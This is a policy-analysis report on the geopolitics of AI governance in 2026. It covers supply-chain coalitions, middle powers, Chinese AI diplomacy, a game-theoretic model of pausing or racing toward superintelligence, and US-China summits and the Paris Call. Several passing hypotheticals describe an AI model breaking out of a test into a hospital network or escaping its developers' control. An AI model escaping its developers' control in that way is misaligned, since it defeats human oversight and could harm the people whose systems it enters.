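Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on the AI supply chain, began in December 2025 with a declaration on cooperation in minerals, energy, chipmaking, computing and logistics. Its members want to protect sensitive technology and reduce dependencies that others can use to coerce them. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (June 2026) also lists the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece. The declaration does not guarantee members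 a quantity of chips or continued access to a model, and Singapore was subject to the licence requirements of November 2026 despite being a member.

Both the supply programmes and the controls rely on American companies being central to the network. If partners build on those companies, Washington gains customers and influence. Each time it uses that influence against partners, it gives them a reason to build on something else. The Biden administration had tried to avoid this by sorting countries into tiers for chip exports, but this also annoyed some allies because it put western Europe in a better tier than much of eastern Europe. The Trump administration abandoned that system in 2025. The June order was even less selective, making no distinction between Canadian and Chinese nationals.

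Washington could make its supply more dependable by promising notice before a cut-off, or by exempting named allies in advance. Either step would limit what it could do in an emergency. A partner would also be safer if American companies needed something from it. AI Frontiers suggests that Europe offer computing capacity, which is scarce enough that Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month for it. But Europe's high energy costs and slow planning procedures would make that capacity hard to build quickly.

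### Why middle powers want shared rules

Countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore can't match American or Chinese spending on AI, and foreign companies hold much of the private power in their markets. CERRE finds that these middle powers favour both rules agreed among many countries and soft law, meaning standards and principles that courts can't enforce. An American developer might leave the Canadian market rather than follow a rule that exists only in Canada, but leaving Canada, Japan, Britain and the EU together would be much harder. Soft law is also easier for governments to agree on when they have little power to compel foreign companies.

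The Trump administration prefers deals with one country at a time, according to Chatham House. That usually favours the stronger side, since each partner negotiates without knowing what the others have accepted. Earlier in 2026, Carney proposed a coalition in which Canada, Britain and European countries would share computing resources with Japan and South Korea. AI Frontiers suggests that such a group could also buy AI jointly, much as several European governments pooled their orders for the Eurofighter jet, though it concedes that these countries have few channels for coordinating on AI.

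### Trading on a position between the powers

Some middle powers try to benefit from the rivalry between the United States and China. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls them technological swing states. They have real technical and political capacity and ties to both countries, but they can't impose rules on the whole system. Their influence comes from remaining useful to both sides.

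Tran argues that governments turn to audits, certificates and disclosure rules because even someone with full access to an advanced AI model's weights may be unable to explain its output. The United States and China can't readily verify each other's claims about AI, so a country that both trust might test systems, certify them or translate one side's standards into terms the other accepts.

Tran compares three countries through case studies and process tracing, which means following events step by step to see whether a proposed cause produced the result. Tran uses terms from network theory to describe each country's position but does not measure the networks.

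| Country | What gives it influence | Strategy | Tran's main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **South Korea** | More than 60 percent of world memory-chip output | Delay and hedging | Waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their factories in China |
| **Singapore** | Undersea cables, data centres and trusted regulators | Selective alignment, a different partner for each task | A voluntary AI governance framework that draws on several countries' standards |
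| **India** | Ties to developing countries as well as American-led groups | Normative intermediation, or reshaping what others regard as the goal | The 2023 G20 summit, where it moved discussion of AI towards development and inclusion |

South Korea sent more than half of its chip exports to China in 2024, but it depends on the United States for its military security. The open-ended US waivers gave its companies time to adjust without openly choosing a side. Tran acknowledges that these waivers were fragile. At the end of 2025, the US government replaced them with licences that need renewal each year.

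The evidence for India is weaker. Other governments adopted its language about development, but Tran would need records of their earlier positions to show that India changed what they wanted. A government gives up almost nothing by adding a sentence about inclusion to a declaration. The three cases are also all countries that used their position with some success, so they can't show how often the strategy fails.

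Being swing states did not get India or South Korea better access to Fable 5 in June 2026. India's Narendra Modi and South Korea's Lee Jae-myung were among the leaders at Evian, but Indians and Koreans lost access at the same moment as everyone else and got it back no sooner. The eighteen-day interruption may have been too short for bargaining to work. Still, the episode suggests that swing states have more influence over slow decisions, such as chip licences and technical standards, than over an order that takes effect the same evening.

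### What China offers developing countries

China offers developing countries models they can download, training for officials and engineers, and a role in new institutions. It announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and sponsored a UN resolution on AI training and capacity in 2024. In July 2025 it published an action plan for international cooperation and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters.

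In *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Davutoğlu interprets China's 2025 proposals as soft power. The proposals include respect for sovereignty, fair access to AI's benefits and a role for the UN, while the American plan of the same month relies more on trusted networks of allies. Davutoğlu argues that China also wants to make its state-led system respectable abroad and to write rules rather than follow them. An African government could accept China's training without sharing those goals.

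Use of Chinese models is better evidence of their uptake than diplomatic support for China. More than 140 countries sponsored China's UN resolution, and the United States supported it too. Microsoft, which sells competing services, estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. In 2025, Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen as the basis for a model of South-East Asian languages, after building earlier versions on Meta's Llama. These examples show that Chinese models have spread beyond China's closest partners, but they don't show that diplomacy was the reason. According to AI Frontiers, adopters often choose Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough.

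Beijing can't switch off a copy of Qwen on a Kenyan server, which makes such models attractive to a government that saw what happened to Fable 5. China could gain influence later if that government came to rely on new versions, Chinese cloud companies or Chinese engineers. The model may also carry China's political restrictions, at least until someone retrains it. For now, developing countries can choose between American models, which are usually better but easier to withdraw, and Chinese models, which are some months behind but remain available.

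### An aim or a tool?

The 2026 record shows no clear case of the United States accepting a smaller lead in AI, or a greater risk of losing it, to keep its partners supplied. In June it excluded partners along with rivals, and in September it wanted American systems secured before British testers saw new models. The export programme requires no sacrifice, because it earns money and spreads American technology.

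The June order is uncertain evidence of how Washington treats its allies. It also deprived American users, and officials who acted quickly may hardly have considered allies. They may also have thought the danger was much greater than Anthropic did. The reversal over Britain in October suggests that Washington gives some weight to relations with a close ally when it has little to lose, though the administration gave no public reason for the reversal. On this evidence, Washington uses alliances mainly to stay ahead and to sell its technology.

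The weaker partners have made clearer sacrifices. The Netherlands and Japan gave up some sales to China when they restricted exports of chipmaking machines, and South Korean companies accepted limits on their factories there. Each government had its own security worries about China, so pleasing Washington was not the only motive. But a Dutch or Korean negotiator would probably give up some exports to protect good relations with the United States, while American negotiators have so far had little need to make similar sacrifices.

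## How do the other aims change the payoffs of an agreement?

A pause on advanced AI might slow US growth and give China time to build its own chips. A model that counts only the risk of catastrophe and the advantage of leading leaves out both effects. Adding one term to the moratorium formula of Roussel and colleagues includes them and shows how large they would have to be to change a government's choice. Roussel and colleagues did not propose this extension, which is an illustration made for this report, and nobody has measured the new term.

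### One more term

The term x is the net value of racing over pausing for all of a government's other aims together. It is positive if racing brings growth that a pause would prevent, and negative if a pause would calm the public or help domestic chipmakers catch up. The government adds x to its payoff whenever it races, whatever its rival does. The unit is the same as before, so an x of 0.1 is worth a tenth as much as winning safely.

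The effect of x depends on two probabilities. Let P again be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. Pᴿ is its chance of winning if it races while its rival pauses, and Pᴾ its chance if it pauses while its rival races:

Pᴿ = P / [P + (1 − P)e^(−(1 − s)/σ)]

Pᴾ = P / [P + (1 − P)e^((1 − s)/σ)]

With the earlier baseline (equal capability, W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1), Pᴿ is about 0.818 and Pᴾ about 0.182.

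If the state and its rival both pause, there is no catastrophe. If the state races while the rival pauses, the probability of catastrophe is Pᴿ(1 − s), or about 12.3 percent. Each extra unit of C, the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, therefore lowers the payoff of racing by 0.123, so C must rise by x/0.123 to cancel a bonus of x for racing. In general, the bonus raises the earlier threshold, the value of C above which the state prefers to pause when its rival does, by x/[Pᴿ(1 − s)].

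If the state and its rival both race, the probability of catastrophe is 15 percent whoever wins. If the state pauses while the rival races, it still has an 18.2 percent chance of winning, and its system would then be safe. Pausing therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by Pᴾ(1 − s), or only 2.7 percentage points. As a result, the earlier threshold for pausing while the rival races rises by x/[Pᴾ(1 − s)].

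An x of 0.1 raises the first threshold from 1.59 to 2.40 and the second from 8.86 to 12.52. The second rises more than four times as much because pausing while a rival races removes little danger. A modest benefit from racing is therefore enough to outweigh a large fear of catastrophe when the rival is racing.

### How much difference a small x makes

At C = 2, the original model is an assurance game. Each state gets 0.50 if both pause and −0.06 if it pauses alone. Changing x affects only the two payoffs from racing.

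| x for both states | Race alone | Both race | Game | Confidence in the rival needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.53 | Deadlock | No level is enough |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.23 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.13 | Assurance game | 79% |
| −0.10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | Assurance game | 37% |
| −0.20 | 0.25 | −0.08 | Harmony game | None |

When x is zero for both states, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. When x is −0.2 for both, each state pauses whatever the other does. The top row shows a deadlock, which the original formula could not produce between equal states. At C = 2, the deadlock appears once x passes 0.375.

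Trust matters only when x is within a fairly narrow range. A state whose x is above about 0.05 races even if certain that its rival will pause, and one whose x is below about −0.19 pauses even if certain that its rival will race. Between those values, a state pauses only if it is confident enough that its rival will too, and each 0.01 increase in x raises the confidence it needs by about four percentage points. Diplomats who can't increase trust between two governments might therefore do as well by reducing the agreement's harm to growth or secrecy.

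The states need not have the same x. If one state has +0.1 and the other −0.1, the average is still zero, but the first now races whatever the other does. The second would join a pause but prefers racing to pausing alone, so mutual racing is the only stable outcome. A government that favors a pause cannot make up for one that doesn't, at least without offering it something.

Whether an x of 0.05 is large depends on how much a government thinks superintelligence is worth. To an official who expects the winner to dominate the world, a twentieth of that prize is worth far more than Nvidia could ever earn in China. An official who doubts that anyone will build superintelligence soon may care more about next year's growth than about a small chance of the prize. The other aims therefore have the most influence on governments that take superintelligence least seriously. Those governments are also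 likely to underrate the danger, which hurts the prospects for a treaty.

### Leaders and laggards

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), states' incentives to join an agreement are sensitive to the capability gap between the leading state and the next. The paper puts the gap between the United States and China at about seven months.

A capability lead of 0.2 produced Subversion earlier, in which the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. At the same lead, an x of 0.1 raises the leader's threshold for joining a pausing rival by about 0.69 and the laggard's by about 1.77. A laggard that races alone probably still loses, so it adds less danger than a leader would and has less reason to hold back for safety.

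Other aims can also help an agreement. At C = 2, a laggard with no other aims keeps racing until the harm reaches 3.56. If its x is −0.1, that threshold falls to about 1.80, and both states pause. China's x would be negative if a pause protected its social order, let existing AI keep spreading and gave its chipmakers time, but positive if a pause cut it off from growth or the treaty let Americans inspect its data centres.

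### Four agreements, four sets of costs

The sign of x depends on what the terms of a particular agreement require a government to give up. Four kinds of agreement are worth comparing. A pause on frontier training forbids new runs above some limit but leaves existing models in use. On-site inspection lets foreigners or international officials into data centres and laboratories. Under incident reporting, governments tell each other about serious accidents. Limits on public release keep the most capable models from ordinary users or stop developers from publishing the models' weights.

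In the table, a plus sign means the aim favours staying out of the agreement, and a minus sign means it favours joining. The signs are judgements based on how governments have behaved so far.

| Aim | Pause on frontier training | On-site inspection | Incident reporting | Limits on public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Political stability** | − if it delays mass job losses | + where the government guards its secrecy | Slightly + if reports could embarrass it | − where it fears uncontrolled speech; + where voters would object |
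| **Growth** | + where frontier investment supports the economy; near 0 where diffusion does | Slightly + because of trade secrets and delays | Slightly − if fewer accidents increase public trust | + because AI spreads more slowly |
| **Sovereignty** | − for a country that needs time to catch up; + if the treaty forbids it to | + because outsiders enter essential facilities | Near 0 | + for a country that relies on open-weight models |
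| **Alliances** | + if the leaders bargain without their partners | − if partners see the results | − because early warnings reassure partners | + for a government that wins friends by supplying models |

A treaty can combine several of these agreements, and their contributions to x then add up. Suppose, with invented values, that a pause on training would lower the United States' payoff by 0.06 through slower growth and by 0.02 through worse relations with allies, but raise it by 0.04 by delaying job losses. Its x is then 0.04, and at C = 2 it should pause only if it is about 96 percent sure that China will pause too. If the treaty clearly lets companies keep selling and improving existing products, the loss from slower growth might fall to 0.02. Then x would be zero and the United States would need to be only 79 percent sure, even if the danger and China's behaviour stayed the same.

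The European Union and Canada would see the same pause differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, makes the United States and China the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other states with significant power over AI could join later, but the draft keeps the number of parties small so that the council can act quickly. European governments might welcome the safety but object to two foreign powers deciding which models Europe may build.

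Inspection is the hardest of the four for a secretive government to accept. To confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model, an inspector has to learn what it is doing instead, which might be police surveillance, political filtering or military planning. American generals and companies would have similar objections, though exposure would threaten them less than it would threaten the Communist Party. The draft treaty reduces this problem somewhat by also supporting each side's independent efforts to verify compliance, since a government may tolerate a rival's satellites more readily than visits by the rival's engineers.

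Incident reporting requires much less. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests a system in which companies and research institutions carry out standard risk assessments and share the results. The system would be modelled on the World Health Organization's rules for reporting epidemics and the International Civil Aviation Organization's collection of incident reports. The main difficulty may be deciding what counts as an incident. China might want to include cases in which a foreign chatbot spreads banned political material, which few American officials would regard as incidents.

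An agreement on release limits would suit China's censors if it extended China's clearance of public chatbots to the rest of the world, but limits on open-weight models would work against its AI Plus policy. China's x for such an agreement could be positive or negative, depending on whether the limits covered all open models or only the few most dangerous. Limits on open models would also deprive Europe of a fallback when an American supplier cuts off a user such as a hospital.

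### When growth arrives every year

The term x adds the other aims as a one-time sum, but governments would gain or lose growth every year while the race continued. Abraham and colleagues allow for this in their repeated game, where the interim returns depend on whether both countries hold back, both accelerate or only one does. With a single x, the bonus from racing is the same whatever the rival does.

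They also consider a harsher strategy, in which both countries hold back until either accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, joint restraint can last provided that it brings a higher return in the rounds before AGI than joint acceleration does. A country that would gain a lot by cheating for one round may still hold back, because it would lose the higher return in every later round. This result is encouraging only if joint restraint does bring the higher return, and a government that believes faster development means faster growth will think the opposite.

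Fudenberg and Koh analyze the tradeoff between steady profits and the risk of disaster more fully. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The speed of safety research, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, is g. Pacing means that firms level with each other advance at speed g, while a leader may wait for its rival and for safety research to catch up.

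The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing, starting from the edge of safety, as valuable as it is under the actual, rising risk. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, pacing remains an equilibrium but endless racing does not.

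With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the hazard cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.3 the firms race, at 0.9 they could settle into either racing or pacing, and at 1.2 they can pace but cannot sustain an endless race.

Reducing β to 0.5 means that one firm's progress does the other less harm. The lower cutoff then rises to 0.75, so the danger must be greater before the firms can pace at all. Milder rivalry makes pacing harder because both firms earn more from racing together, so each gives up more by slowing down. If AI makes the United States and China richer at the same time, their shared prosperity could be an obstacle to a pause.

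These firms are only loosely comparable to governments. In a disaster, the firms lose only their future profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms also took account of society's losses. A government that cares about its citizens' lives has more to lose than a firm, but it also has voters or party officials who may judge it on this year's economy.

### What inspection buys

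Inspection has drawbacks that belong in x, but it also makes cheating less useful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an agreement by how much a state would improve its chance of winning the race by being the first to break it. The paper argues that this advantage may be smaller under an agreement that only checks what states do, even though such an agreement may look fragile because states could suddenly abandon it.

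In the extended model, inspection of this kind lowers Pᴿ. If inspectors would notice a secret project early enough to cut its chance of winning from 82 to 65 percent, the first threshold would fall from 1.59 to 0.54. But if opening its laboratories lowers the government's payoff by 0.1, the threshold goes back up to 1.56. The same draft agreement might therefore make a government that cares little about secrecy much readier to pause, while this one gains almost nothing from inspection.

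In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm sees its rival's new capability only after a fixed delay, during which a cheating rival can build up a lead. Pacing fails even with no delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and survives any delay if the hazard is high enough. In between, it survives only if the delay is short enough.

How long a delay pacing can survive depends heavily on the danger. With the same values of α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that stays constant once capability has passed the safety threshold, their formula gives a limit of 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9 and 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Governments that see only a moderate danger would therefore need to watch each other much more closely, although they would have less reason to put up with the intrusion. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators working inside the companies, who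 may be more acceptable than inspectors from a rival state.

### Repaying the loser

In the example with opposite values of x, the two states end up racing even though both would do better if both paused. The reluctant state gets 0.23 from mutual racing and 0.50 from a mutual pause, but it could get 0.55 by racing alone. The willing state can make up the difference of 0.05 with a concession on another matter, such as tariffs, for as long as both keep to the pause. It can give up as much as 0.15, because it gets 0.50 from a mutual pause and only 0.35 from racing alone. Any concession between 0.05 and 0.15 makes the pause stable, if the reluctant state gains as much from it as the willing state loses. Mutual racing remains stable too, so the two states still have to trust each other.

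States can bargain over several matters at once, so that a gain on one makes up for a loss on another. This is called issue linkage. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, noted that most well-known cases came from countries trying to use their power in one area to get their way in another. They used the economics of exchange to consider how linkage could also help both sides reach more agreements. A concession is especially useful if the giver loses little by it and the receiver values it highly. For example, China might care more about getting ordinary chips than the United States cares about withholding them.

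Adding an issue can also make a negotiation fail. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) uses international cases to study how added issues create, enlarge, shrink or eliminate the range of deals that both sides would accept. If a government has promised voters never to lower a certain tariff, tying an AI agreement to a cut in that tariff could prevent a deal on either.

The best statistical evidence comes from research on military alliances. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) compared successful and failed negotiations over European alliances from 1860 to 1945 and found that offers to include trade substantially increased the probability of agreement. A study of signed treaties alone couldn't show whether the offers made any difference. But states that negotiate an alliance usually want to help each other against someone else, while the United States and China would each be bargaining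 with the rival it fears most. Concessions are harder to make when they strengthen a rival rather than an ally.

The two governments already discuss AI alongside trade. At their September 2026 summit they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and extended a trade truce by two months, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This doesn't show that either agreement depended on the other, but it does mean that trouble in one area could spread to the other. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes how new American chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal were testing the improved relations two months after the summit.

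The giver also has to be able to withdraw a concession. A government can restore a tariff if it catches the other side training a forbidden model, but it can't take back a chip design it has shared. The best concessions to offer in return for a pause are therefore delivered gradually.

### More than two states

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that concerns about relative gains hinder cooperation between two states, but matter much less if the original situation was not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors.

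Suppose an agreement gives one state a gain of 3 and its partner a gain of 5. If the first state cares only about the difference between them, it falls 2 behind and should refuse. But if eight other states stay outside the agreement and gain nothing, the first state's nine rivals gain about 0.56 on average. The first state gains about 2.44 more than that average, so it may accept even though its partner gains more.

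Joseph Grieco, whose evidence on trade supported the realist view, objected in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal answered with a further proof that did not rely on those assumptions. Mosher (2003), *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, assumes instead that states compare percentage gains and that new states appear when an old one breaks up. Under these assumptions, relative gains can often still hinder cooperation as the number of states grows. The second assumption fits the end of the Soviet Union better than it fits AI, where a new competitor would be an existing country that had caught up.

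Snidal allowed that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are central. A few states are central to frontier AI, so his result gives little reassurance about the prospects for a training pause. It is more relevant to incident reporting, which dozens of countries could join. Canada would be very unlikely to withhold a warning about a dangerous model because Japan might benefit slightly more from it.

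Agreements among many countries face a different problem, because when one country cuts pollution, others enjoy the cleaner air without paying for it. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) recalls the classic finding that, without further incentives, typically only two or three countries voluntarily join such an agreement. Economists have since studied remedies including payments between members, punishments, reputation and linking the agreement to other issues. A pause on frontier AI would also protect countries that had not joined, but two or three members might be enough at first if only they could build the most advanced systems. As others caught up, the members would have to offer them something too, and a promise of access to existing models might appeal to countries that lost access in June 2026.

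### Can a free term explain anything?

A sceptic can object that x makes the model impossible to refute, because any government that races can be said to have had a positive x, and any that pauses a negative one. Waltz's complaint about studying aims would then fully apply.

The original model has a milder form of the same weakness. Nobody can observe C directly either, so the model's defenders can explain any race by saying that governments do not yet fear catastrophe enough. Adding x, a second unobserved quantity, makes this weakness worse because when a government races, an analyst can't tell whether its C was low or its x was high.

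The remedy is to fix the sign of each contribution before a negotiation and state what evidence would show that sign to be wrong. Comparing a government's responses to different offers helps separate x from C. Suppose a government is offered a choice between on-site inspectors and equally reliable remote checks. The danger of superintelligence is the same under both, so if the government accepts only the remote checks, fear of catastrophe can't be the reason.

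| Expected sign | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection is + for political stability in China | It refuses inspectors but accepts equally reliable remote checks | It accepts inspectors on the same terms as the United States |
| Release limits are − for political stability in China | It seeks limits on models that spread banned speech but pose little physical danger | It seeks limits only on physically dangerous models |
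| A training pause is + for growth in the United States | It asks to exempt profitable models that are as dangerous as the rest | Its position is the same in a boom and a slump |
| A training pause is − for sovereignty in China | It wants the pause to last until its own chips are ready | It drops its support for domestic chips once foreign supply is secure |
| A bilateral pause is + for alliances in the United States | It delays terms it likes because its partners object | It signs without consulting them |

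Each of these observations could mislead. A government may refuse inspectors to protect military secrets, which have more to do with its lead than with its political stability. It may also refuse at first just to get better terms, as Frieden's warning about strategies implies. Researchers would have to look at several offers, and at how the government responded when the other side met its stated objection.

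Timing offers another check. A frightening accident should raise C for every government but leave most of x unchanged, while an election or a recession should change x but leave C mostly unchanged. If a government becomes more willing to pause after an AI system escapes its developers' control, but not after its economy recovers, the two-factor model has predicted better. If it becomes more willing after the recovery but not after the escape, growth belongs in the model. If China admits inspectors but still refuses to pause, an analyst who had blamed secrecy for its refusal should set that part of x to zero rather than replace it with another aim.

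## Do real negotiations show these aims at work?

If governments care about political control and growth, they should agree most easily on texts that leave domestic rules and industry alone. They should be more reluctant when a text requires inspection or limits on companies, as the signs in the earlier table of aims by agreement imply. Real negotiations mostly fit this pattern, but the two-factor model often predicts the same results, because inspectors can also learn military secrets and limits on companies can shrink a country's lead. Clauses that affect political control or growth but hardly affect who is ahead are the most useful for telling the two explanations apart.

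### Cybercrime and "information security"

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, deals mainly with crimes that target or use computers. Its members must outlaw hacking, illegal interception, damage to data, computer fraud, child sexual abuse images and commercial copyright piracy. Negotiators put racist propaganda in a separate protocol, largely because the United States could not accept restrictions on speech that its constitution protects.

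Russia belonged to the Council of Europe at the time but never signed the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. It objected above all to Article 32, which lets police in one country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, as long as someone with legal authority over the data consents.

Russia and China preferred to negotiate about "information security", which covers the content of messages as well as the safety of networks. In 2011 they and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct at the United Nations under which governments would have cooperated against information that "undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability". Suppose a student in Berlin runs a website that criticizes the Chinese Communist Party, and someone in China knocks it offline. The Budapest Convention makes knocking the website offline a crime, but under the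 proposed code governments could have treated the website itself as a threat to China's stability.

In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on a cybercrime treaty that Russia had proposed. Russia's 2021 draft included offences of extremism and incitement to "subversive or armed activities". China later suggested outlawing false information that could cause serious social disorder. The General Assembly adopted the final text of the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote in December 2024, and the convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. China, Russia, Britain and the EU signed it there, but the United States did not.

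| Subject | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism, subversion and false information | No such offences | Russia and China lost, though states may still negotiate a protocol with more offences |
| Sovereignty | A separate article bars states from exercising police or court powers on each other's territory | Russia and China won, with wording that earlier UN crime treaties already contained |
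| Police access to data abroad by consent | No counterpart to Budapest's Article 32 | Russia won |
| Sharing electronic evidence | Covers any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Blurred |
| Human rights | A clause rules out reading the treaty as permission to suppress free expression | Its supporters won, after Iran's attempt to delete it failed by 102 votes to 23 |

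The clause on evidence can still cover speech that the treaty does not list as an offence. If a country punishes insults to its president with five years in prison, such an insult counts as a serious crime, and the country's police can ask another member for a critic's emails. The other government may refuse if the insult is legal under its own law, or if it believes the police want to punish political opinions, but a government that also jails its critics could hand the emails over.

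A rival explanation, distrust, fits Article 32 well. A state that shelters useful hackers, or fears foreign spies, has good reason to keep foreign police away from its servers. But distrust doesn't explain the proposed speech offences, since banning extremist posts would not improve Russia's hacking. A realist could answer that propaganda is a weapon and that instability weakens a state, but would then be conceding that the model has to include the rulers' political survival.

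The cybercrime record is therefore more useful than most of the AI record for telling the two explanations apart. It also suggests that the aim has limits, because Russia and China signed the treaty without the speech offences they had asked for. They gave up little control by signing, since they could still punish the same speech at home.

### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

The American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing meeting, China was the first to announce a result on AI. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He wanted the two countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance.

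CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, written the following week, noted that the United States had made no similar announcement and that China had given no date. Trump's comments suggested that the leaders' discussion of AI had covered little beyond working together on safety standards. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there had been no discussion of chip export controls, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang had joined the trip.

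Both governments announced the results of the Washington summit. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), reported a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and an agreement to set up a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two results but kept the term "AI", although the White House had said both leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred name.

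At preparatory talks in New York, officials had discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither government accepted a limit on its developers. On advanced AI regulation, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is", according to Mills' *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026).

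The channel requires little of either side. If an American model broke out of a test and into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing, but nothing in the announcements would oblige it to let Chinese engineers examine the model or to stop training the next one. Nearly two months after the summit, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). That could be useful, but each side would choose what to share.

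US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese readout, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had already affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described goes further, but he gave no way to check whether an officer had considered an AI's recommendation or simply approved it.

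All these results fit the expected pattern. None of them affects censorship, laboratories or sales, and no official account of the three meetings mentions inspections or a pause on training.

Distrust could have produced the same results. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Before the Washington summit, Chinese commentators suspected that the US government wanted talks because it feared losing the race, and they expected it to tighten its controls further (Asia Times (2026)). Low concern about catastrophe could also explain the results, since a government that thinks a disaster unlikely will not give up much to prevent one.

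The record is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because neither government is known to have proposed a pause with remote checks. If the United States had proposed one and China had refused, China's reasons might have supported one explanation over another.

Greer's statement that export controls did not come up in May is slightly stronger evidence, because a government that wanted only to catch up should have pressed for better chips at every meeting. It also fits China's refusal of the H200. But the account comes from an American official, and China may have raised the subject elsewhere or expected to be turned down.

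### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration published by the French president's office (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The two available lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government's copy (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

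The Canadian prime minister's office listed six of those states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and added a tenth company, Sakana AI, according to Anadolu's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The Call is open to new signatories, so the lists may date from different times. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

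The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a shared public store of test methods and results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Policymakers commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers commit to disclosing known risks and to being able to shut down models they control, including during training.

Each of the more demanding promises has a loophole. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards, but only those that national authorities set or recognise, so developers in a country without such standards have nothing to comply with. On incidents, they will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no limit on capability or computing power, no deadline and no penalty. The French group CeSIA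 complained that it lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

Two other passages protect growth and sovereignty. The declaration describes AI as an unprecedented driver of economic progress, and its section on the removal of safeguards calls for preserving the benefits of open-weight models. A strict safety text might have restricted these models, but Europe could fall back on them if it lost access to American ones, and two signatories, Mistral and Hugging Face, have businesses built on them.

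The two-factor model explains the Paris Call less well than it explains the summits. Most of the states that signed the call have almost no chance of building superintelligence first. In the moratorium formula of Roussel and colleagues, with W = 1 and a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a state that is certain to lose the race has a payoff of 0 if the winner pauses and −0.15C if the winner races. At C = 2, that is a loss of 0.30. Such a state should want the strictest possible limits on the leaders, but the nine governments signed a text that sets no limits.

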